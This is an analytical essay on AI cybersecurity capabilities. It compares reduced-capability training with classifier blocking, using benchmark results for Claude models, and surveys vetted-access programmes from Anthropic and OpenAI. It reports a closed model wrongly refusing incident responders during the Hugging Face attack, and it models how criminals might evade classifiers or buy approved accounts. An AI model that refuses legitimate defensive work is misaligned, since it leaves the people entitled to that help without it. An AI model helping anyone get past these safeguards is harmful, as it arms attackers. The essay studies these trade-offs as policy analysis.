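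Later models seem to have become better at cyber tasks as they improved generally. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was already somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. About two months later, Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits on a benchmark where Opus 4.8 had written 2. Anthropic attributes the increase to general improvement. It says only that it did not "deliberately" train Opus 5 on security, so the model may still have had some accidental practice, since any large collection of programming exercises is likely to include a few security bugs.

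### Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in hacking tests

Anthropic tested the capabilities of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the models can do when classifiers don't block them.

OSS-Fuzz is an internal test named after a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they crash. The model gets a fully patched program and a place to start feeding it input, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The test has about 830 of these starting points, from 228 projects. Causing a memory-related crash scores 0.2, gaining more control over the program's memory scores 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and taking control of what the program does next earns the full score of 1.

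The Firefox test starts from flaws that an earlier model had found. Anthropic gives each model 50 groups of crashes in version 147 of the browser and asks it to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Each model gets five attempts per group, or 250 in total. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains the damage from a successful attack, so a model's full score doesn't mean its exploits would work against an ordinary user's browser.

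ExploitBench tests the model on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model can earn up to 16 flags as it progresses from a crash to arbitrary code execution. Anthropic ran 410 attempts, ten for each flaw. Five of the ten were ordinary attempts, and in the other five the test program told the model to keep going if it stopped early.

CyScenarioBench, from the testing firm Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages that depend on one another. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios, which include defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

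| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial success (% of attempts) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Firefox, full exploits (% of attempts) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | about 47 |

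Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The Firefox result is the most convincing evidence of this. The OSS-Fuzz result is weaker evidence because the counts are small. Two equally good models would split 17 exploits 13 to 4, or more unevenly, about one time in twenty by chance.

Anthropic also used ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt had a two-hour limit. This result is a little less reliable because each model judged whether its own exploit had used the intended flaw.

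The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and found hardly any gap between it and two Mythos models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as both Mythos models. On Doing Life, which has some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23. No model had got further at the time, although both Mythos models completed more steps on average. On Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 did better on average than Mythos 5 but never finished, while Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three, had finished in three of ten attempts.

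AISI concluded that all three models were similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks once they had a way in. Its ranges mainly test how well a model explores a network and links known weaknesses, and the missing training apparently did little harm to those skills.

Opus 5 is "reduced" only in comparison with Mythos, and it still performs well against other companies' models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 practice websites and web services whose source code they can't see. In late November 2026, Opus 5 ranked first with 22 solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12. The only other Anthropic model in the ranking, Haiku 5.5, solved none.

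### Why finding flaws survived better than exploiting them

Finding a security flaw in source code is much like ordinary debugging. The programmer reads the code, works out what it assumes about its input and looks for an input that breaks the assumption. A coding model practises this constantly, because it has to find bugs before it can fix them. So Anthropic could leave every security exercise out of training and still teach the model most of the skill.

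Writing an exploit involves work that programmers rarely do. An exploit writer has to turn a crash into control over memory, then get around protections that place data at unpredictable addresses or detect when something has overwritten it. A programmer who finds the same crash just fixes the bug. General coding practice therefore teaches less of what an exploit writer needs, so leaving security exercises out of training should matter more.

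The Firefox figures fit this explanation. When Mythos 5 made any measurable progress on an attempt, it went on to produce a full exploit 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 5 and 13 per cent for Opus 4.8. All three models could usually make some progress, and they differed mainly in whether they could complete an exploit.

Part of the contrast probably comes from how the tests measure success, though. A full exploit is a chain of steps that fails if any one step fails, so a small general weakness can look like the loss of a particular skill. A model that gets each of ten steps right 99 per cent of the time finishes nine times in ten, while one that gets each right 95 per cent of the time finishes only six times in ten. On ExploitBench, for example, Opus 5 earned an average of 10.14 flags to Mythos 5's 10.80 in the attempts with encouragement, or 6 per cent fewer, but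 it wrote 25 per cent fewer full exploits across all attempts.

OSS-Fuzz may also be too easy to show differences between models that are good at finding flaws. Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, found flaws on 78.7 per cent of the targets, slightly fewer than either older model, while its full exploits rose to 17. All three models scored between 78 and 80 per cent, so the remaining targets may be too hard for all three. If so, Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding unusual flaws without the test showing it.

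Opus 5 giving up too early explains little of the gap. Telling it to keep going raised its average on ExploitBench only from 9.62 flags to 10.14, whereas giving up early had been a large part of the problem for gpt-oss a year before.

### What else separates the two models

SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploits as deliberate. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't show how much of that weakness was deliberate, because the models also differ in other ways. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the security exercises. Anthropic did not describe Mythos 5's training when it announced Opus 5, so readers can only infer that Mythos 5 had more security training.

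Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equal on general work. Anthropic's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, rates Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on eight of thirteen benchmarks at about half the cost. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5 per cent of Fable 5's best score. Results on research engineering were mixed. Opus 5 made a program for training language models run 14.2 times faster, compared with 8.4 times for Mythos 5, but its compiler passed 81 per cent of the hard tests, compared with 85 per cent for Mythos 5's.

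These results support Anthropic's account. If Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in general but falls well behind at exploits, it probably lacks something specific to exploits, and security training is the obvious candidate.

The science results complicate this. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every life-science test, by 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry and 7.7 in predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. It also did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of dangerous biology. Yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger at biology and says Opus 5 has important limitations on long research tasks it has to do alone. Building an exploit is also a long task in which a model has to keep working out what went wrong. Whatever makes Mythos 5 better at long biology projects could make it better at exploits too.

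Opus 5 may be weaker because it is smaller. It costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests a smaller model, although prices also depend on what customers will pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, treats Mythos as the larger model and thinks most tasks don't need one that big. He thinks Opus 5 is weak at both cyberattacks and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided some training. That is plausible, but a difference in size would explain the published scores about as well.

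### Uniform and selective losses

Leaving out training on a dangerous capability weakens the model for every user, including those with approval, because switching off the classifiers on Opus 5 can't add ability that its weights lack. The loss can also spread to work that nobody meant to restrict. For example, a defender may need to know whether a newly reported flaw is exploitable before deciding whether to shut down a server, and a model that is bad at exploits will be bad at judging this.

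A reduced public model is equally limited for every user, but how much it loses depends on the task. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it wrote a quarter fewer full exploits on ExploitBench, two fifths fewer on Firefox and more than two thirds fewer on OSS-Fuzz.

A classifier takes almost nothing away until it triggers. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so differences between their scores roughly show how much the blocks reduce performance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3 per cent, a difference so small that it may be due to chance.

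On security work, the classifiers remove nearly all of the stronger model's advantage. They triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests of Fable 5.1, and on most Anthropic products, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5.1's cyber performance as "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's and does not report separate scores. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 wrote 2 full exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, wrote 222.

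Opus 5 also has classifiers, so it is not a pure example of reduced training. When members of the public ask it for an exploit, the classifiers send the request to Opus 4.8, so the missing training makes little practical difference to them. The model's lower skill did let Anthropic relax the classifiers. Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, mainly because they let anyone look for flaws in source code.

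In the summer of 2026, the reduced model, Opus 5, was a better product than the stronger Fable 5 for checking source code for flaws. Programmers who asked Fable 5 to do this often got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which found flaws on 38.5 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets. Opus 5 handled these requests itself and found flaws on 79.4 per cent. It kept this advantage until September, when Anthropic allowed the same kind of search on Fable 5.1.

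### A hypothetical security team

With invented numbers, it is possible to see when each kind of product serves a defender better. Suppose that a full model completes 90 per cent of a security team's tasks. Behind classifiers, it does equally well on tasks that they don't flag, but flagged tasks go to an older model that completes 30 per cent. A reduced model, with no classifiers, completes 75 per cent of all the tasks. If f is the share of tasks flagged, the blocked model completes

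90 × (1 − f) + 30 × f = 90 − 60f per cent

| Share of tasks flagged (%) | Blocked model completes (%) | Reduced model completes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87 | 75 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 60 | 75 |
| 80 | 42 | 75 |

The blocked model is better for a team that mostly installs patches and reads logs, but the reduced model is better for penetration testers, because the classifiers would flag most of their work. The two are equally good when the share of work flagged equals the full model's lead over the reduced model divided by the full model's lead over the older model, which here is 15 ÷ 60 = 25 per cent.

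A mistaken flag affects the team in the same way as a correct one. Long tasks also raise the flagged share, because one flag partway through can move the rest of the conversation to the older model. If each request had an independent 1 per cent chance of a flag, about 40 per cent of 50-request tasks would contain at least one.

Suppose a criminal uses the same products, and the classifiers would flag all his tasks if he didn't try to evade them. Without evasion, the blocked model completes 30 per cent of his tasks and the reduced model completes 75 per cent. If he gets past the classifiers on a share p of his tasks, the blocked model completes 30 + 60p per cent, so it remains the safer choice unless he gets past them on more than three quarters of his tasks.

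A deeper reduction changes this. If the reduced model completed only 40 per cent of tasks, it would be safer than the blocked model if the criminal got past the classifiers more than one time in six. But defenders would prefer the blocked model unless it flagged more than 83 per cent of their work. When the loss is the same on every task, the developer can't make the model less useful to attackers without making it equally less useful to defenders. The example assumes such a uniform loss, which makes the reduced model look slightly better than it is. Penetration testers ask for exploits more than most people do, and Opus 5 lost the most on exploits.

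### What newer models do

Withholding security training did not keep Anthropic's cheaper models behind for long. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, two months after Opus 5 and three weeks after Mythos 5.1. It matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 solved 67.6 per cent of CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and scored 81.3 against 78.3 on a test of rediscovering known flaws. Opus 5.5 was in practice no longer a reduced model, whether or not Anthropic had again avoided training it on cyber tasks.

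For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the written rules it used for Opus 5 but temporarily widened the safety margin. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes these safeguards as the ones the company developed for its most capable models.

Anthropic also tightened Sonnet's safeguards. Sonnet 5 had been weak enough at cyberattacks to get lighter safeguards, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of coding agents. By October, the public versions of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all blocked most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

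Anthropic used the reduced model only briefly and now relies on blocking across its main models. This is probably because customers pay for better coding, and models that got better at coding also got better at hacking. Once a public model can do what Mythos could do a few weeks earlier, its lack of security training no longer justifies looser classifiers. A company could stay with reduced training only if it accepted a weaker coding model or found a way to improve coding without improving hacking.

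OpenAI's current models also pair a capable public model that has blocks with a less restricted version for vetted users. There is no sign that OpenAI reduced GPT-6 Astra's ability. Unlike Anthropic, which gives vetted users the same weights with fewer blocks, OpenAI gives them a further-trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In principle, a developer could use further training to keep a dangerous skill out of the public model, by teaching it only to the restricted copy. OpenAI did not do this, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model from which it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, could already write exploits well.

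Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company still offers one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5.2 solved 76.3 per cent of CyScenarioBench. Anthropic also lists 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two figures are not comparable because each company ran its own set of tasks.

Security requests to Fable 5.2 that the classifiers flag still normally go to Opus 4.8, a model from May. The public therefore gets the same help with exploits as it did when Fable 5 came out in June, while the restricted model has improved with each version. Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 132 for Mythos 5. Unless Anthropic chooses a stronger fallback, each new release will leave defenders without approval further behind those who have it.

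## Access for vetted defenders

A developer that blocks an ability can lift the block for one customer by changing a setting on that customer's account. If the developer removes the ability instead, it must maintain a second model for approved defenders or leave them without it. Parameters that the developer loads only for chosen customers would avoid this problem, but so far they exist only in small experiments.

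Refusals are harder to lift than classifiers because they are trained into the model. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced requests without its system-level safeguards, so OpenAI trains separate models for people who need help with such requests. This training has not always lifted enough refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed only 57.3 per cent of the company's advanced test requests.

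A second model also has to be good at everything its users need. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Anthropic avoids this problem by giving approved users of Mythos the same weights the public gets in Fable.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its first access programme, by far its smallest, in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to search source code and compiled programs for flaws and to run penetration tests.

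Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their software before other developers released models as strong. Mythos Preview had already found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists much lower prices for the successor, at $8 and $40.

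On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* lists Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the new members.

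In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing reached at most one in a thousand of them at the time. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

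### The Cyber Verification Program before October

Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for members. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the program's rules in the summer of 2026. Membership was free, and Anthropic aimed to decide on each application within two business days. Members had to let the company retain their data. A customer whose contract ruled this out could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI could not join.

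According to Anthropic's approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the company stopped blocking one named account from basic penetration testing, red teaming (authorised attacks that imitate a real adversary) and bug bounty work. It continued to block ransomware, large-scale data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, the servers that attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. The permission covered only the uses described in the application, and Anthropic could narrow or revoke it.

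However, approval could not make up for a model's reduced capabilities. Members could use Opus 5 with fewer blocks, but it was still weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and Opus 4.8 was weaker still.

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product for large business customers that scans their code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. A person has to approve each patch. Customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit because the product doesn't let them prompt it. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

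This arrangement lets defenders use the strongest model's skill on a task the developer has fixed in advance, which neither a reduced model nor an ordinary classifier allows. It suits routine scanning better than investigation, where each question depends on the last answer. Anyone who reads a detailed finding also learns where the flaw is, so the arrangement's safety depends on customers scanning only their own code.

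### Three tiers from October 2026

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
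| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every other application for that tier. All three tiers still forbid some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

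Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued photo document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must stop using long-lived keys and use login methods that resist phishing. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

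Red Team Access also requires evidence of relevant work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply public information about its services, along with a recent test report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone could therefore fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness.

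Members must accept data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic plans to let some customers keep the retained data on storage they control, but this option was not generally available when Anthropic introduced the tiers. The company publishes seat limits for each member but not the number of members it has admitted.

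### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of a product suite called Daybreak. It has two tiers. OpenAI recommends that most security teams use Daybreak Blue for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and research into new flaws. The capabilities each tier unlocks vary by model.

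| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
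| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The second row includes "usually" because a Blue user whose employer also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on those models. Other Blue users choose between the newest models with ordinary safeguards and older ones with fewer refusals.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. OpenAI's help pages, like Anthropic's, don't give the total number of participants in the access programme.

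Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. They must be at least 18 and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at login. Organisations go through a business check, and OpenAI then reviews whether they are suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says Red customers must also use single sign-on, which puts all staff logins under the employer's control. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed.

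OpenAI's data terms are looser than Anthropic's in one respect, because approved customers can separately request zero data retention, under which OpenAI deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Customers with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents this processing as a way to detect risks that appear only across several interactions.

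OpenAI's published contract for organisations puts most of the risk on the customer. Customers are responsible for everything done with their approved accounts and must cover third-party claims if someone breaks the rules. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A large bank can probably accept these terms, but a five-person firm might reasonably hesitate. A separate version for governments covers only defensive work, and contractors may use it only for the approved government task.

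### Biology

Biologists have fewer such programmes. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cyber programme when it released Mythos 5.1. The biology program offers approved people and organisations looser safeguards for work that Fable's biology classifiers would otherwise interrupt.

Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other. A security team with Specialized Access is still subject to Anthropic's normal biology safeguards, even if it works at a vaccine company. This is sensible, because being a competent penetration tester isn't evidence that someone should have help with viruses.

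### Who waits and who is left out

How long defenders had to prepare depended largely on when Anthropic admitted them. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. By then, Glasswing's launch partners had used a Mythos model for about seven months, the organisations added in June for about five months, and security teams that joined the new Cyber Verification Program on its first day for about four weeks. Those teams were not defenceless, because they could have used Opus 5 with fewer blocks since the summer, and Mythos 5.1 is probably better at hacking than Kimi. But most of the advantage went to organisations that already had large security departments.

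Slow reviews add to this delay. Anthropic's target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but the company says high demand is making reviews take longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Before the change to three tiers, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. It has not published a rejection rate, so outsiders cannot tell how common these mistakes are.

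Individual researchers have the least ability to contest a decision. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant describes passing the identity check and then receiving a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they couldn't find the cause or pass the case on. The applicant says Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which don't let support staff override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also once removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

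Volunteer maintainers of open-source software can apply to Anthropic as individuals, but only for Defense Access. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts but leaves independent maintainers to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. O'Shei somewhat overstates the exclusion, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have routes for individuals. The concern about workload is better founded, since Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, and Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June.

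Anthropic has given money as well as access, including $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, but this fund pays out in credits for using Claude. The credits can help maintainers write patches but don't pay them for the time they spend reviewing them.

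Small firms that do security work for clients face a further obstacle, because both programmes cover only internal work by default. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that a member offers to clients. It now accepts applications for services and for products that don't let customers direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI excludes security services offered to outside customers from Daybreak, according to its onboarding guide, and uses its help page to refer companies with such products to a partner programme.

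Foreign organisations can join both programmes, with limits. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that a government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude an honest hospital supplier because of national laws it can't do much about.

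### When approved access disappears

In June 2026, export controls cut off every approved user of Mythos, including the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the first US organisations to regain access did so under a separate government approval.

Approved defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Even the National Security Agency can lose Mythos, so a small company can hardly count on keeping it. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and OpenAI's terms allow suspension without a refund. A security team that builds its daily work around a restricted model needs a plan for losing it.

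### The Hugging Face incident

A block can also harm defenders who have no time to apply for an exemption. In July 2026, people responding to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, asked a closed model for help. It refused, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Incident response is particularly likely to trigger refusals because responders paste in malicious code and try to work out the attacker's next step. They also have little time, so a two-day review that would be quick for a planned penetration test is slow during an attack.

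The incident is good evidence that legitimate users need a way around mistaken refusals, and that open models can provide one. It is weaker evidence against blocking in general, because better classifiers or approval in advance might have prevented the problem. The responders' success in finding another model shows that part of what the closed model withheld was already available elsewhere, including to attackers, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from unblocked access to the closed model.

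### An incident responder at a small firm

Suppose a five-person firm investigates computer break-ins for local businesses. On a Friday evening, a client finds an unfamiliar program on its file server. The firm's responder has to work out what the program does, find the flaw that let the attacker in, confirm on a copy of the server that the flaw can be exploited, and fix it.

With a reduced model that has no classifiers, she gets help at once. It explains the malicious program and finds a likely flaw in the client's website. It then tries to write an exploit for the copy and fails. She doesn't know whether the flaw is harmless or the model isn't good enough. Suppose that half of such flaws are exploitable, and that the model succeeds on 52 per cent of those, as Opus 5 did on the Firefox test. The chance that the flaw is exploitable despite the failed attempt is

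(0.5 × 0.48) ÷ (0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5) = 0.32

or about one in three. At Mythos 5's success rate of 88 per cent, it would be about one in ten. If she takes the failure as reassurance, she could leave the attacker a way back in.

A stronger model behind classifiers, such as Fable 5.2, helps a defender well until something triggers a block. Anthropic's rules permit analysis of existing malware, but the company warns that its classifiers may interrupt it. Her request for an exploit will almost certainly go to Opus 4.8, which is much worse at writing one. She does see a notice that the answer comes from a weaker model, so she has less reason to treat a failed attempt as conclusive.

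With Defense Access, she could use Mythos 5.2 to analyse the malware and check whether the flaw is real. Full exploit development requires the higher tier, so she might still be blocked if the check becomes complicated. Because the affected server belongs to a client, her firm also needs approval to offer a managed service. It can apply for that only after joining the programme, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If she started on Friday evening and both reviews met their targets, she would have permission about nine days later. Using the model for the client before then would break the programme's terms and could get the firm removed.

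A responder employed directly by the client would need only the first approval. Vetted access is useful to the small firm if somebody completed both applications before the break-in. The firm must also tell the client that Anthropic will retain what the responder sends, which could include confidential files from the server.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is available that evening without an application, both to the firm and to the person who attacked its client. It refused nothing in AISI's tests and is strong at writing exploits, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary office computer. The firm would have to either rent capacity from a hosting company, which would process the client's files, or use a smaller, weaker model on its own machines.

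A sensible firm would apply for vetted access in advance and keep an open model ready for emergencies. This takes some money and a lot of preparation, which small firms usually lack.

### The arguments for staged access

Staged access means giving a dangerous ability first to a few trusted users and then to more people as safeguards improve or the danger falls. Defenders get access first because they need more time than attackers. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw the same day, but a defender has to write a patch, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. If both receive the model at the same time, attackers can act before most patches are installed. The thousands of flaws that Glasswing members found are reasonable evidence that a head start is useful.

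Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Glasswing members could make use of the months before open models caught up only if they and the maintainers had enough people to work through the reports. A longer list of unpatched flaws can also increase the danger if it leaks. These problems don't refute the case for a head start, but they mean a developer should judge a programme by how many flaws its members have fixed and how many users have installed the fixes.

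Supporters also point out that a developer knows who its approved users are, can review what they do and can close their accounts. None of this is possible with downloaded weights. But vetting can't guarantee that the person using an account is the one who passed the checks. A criminal could steal an employee's login, bribe an employee or buy access from a company that joined in order to resell it.

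This problem grows with the number of approved accounts. Suppose each account has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. With 100 accounts, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 accounts it is 63 per cent, and with 100,000 the developer should expect about 100 compromised accounts. Serving the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic has in mind would therefore almost guarantee that some attackers gained access.

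The security rules for members are meant to reduce both the number of stolen accounts and their value to thieves. A thief can't copy a physical security key by sending its owner a fake login page, and a stolen API key expires within seven days. Monitoring may catch the thief sooner. These measures work less well against resale, because the approved person can log in and pass on someone else's requests. OpenAI forbids sharing or selling access without its written consent and makes the customer liable, which should deter a firm with a reputation to lose more than a shell company set up to resell access.

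Vetting can be worthwhile even if some attackers get through. A few dozen attackers who risk losing their accounts are a smaller problem than an unlimited number who don't. The benefit depends on how much the restricted model adds to what attackers could do without it, and each new open model reduces that amount.

### The arguments for open access

With open access, nobody has to persuade an AI company that they are a defender, and a volunteer in a country without Daybreak gets the same model as a bank. Moonshot adds that owners can inspect private code without sending it to anyone. Defenders also can't lose access to an open model in the middle of an investigation because of an export order.

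Critics reply that the same freedom helps attackers at least as much, and that attackers may use it sooner. Defenders with an open model still need time to patch, and an attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't. The developer also can't take the model back if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Open access is therefore easier to justify for abilities that attackers already have than for a large new advance like the one Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview.

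A temporary restriction is useful even if, as advocates of openness can argue, any such advance will soon reach everyone. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and defenders can fix a great deal of software in six months. Once open models have caught up, the block mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules, so developers should then relax it for ordinary accounts instead of asking ever more defenders to apply.

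Who should decide which defenders get access is still an open question. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as kingmakers, which is fair because their approval can now affect which security firms are able to compete. Both companies also sell their own security products, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be best suited to run large projects of this kind. Six months later, Anthropic still made the decisions, with the US government taking part in reviews for the highest tier.
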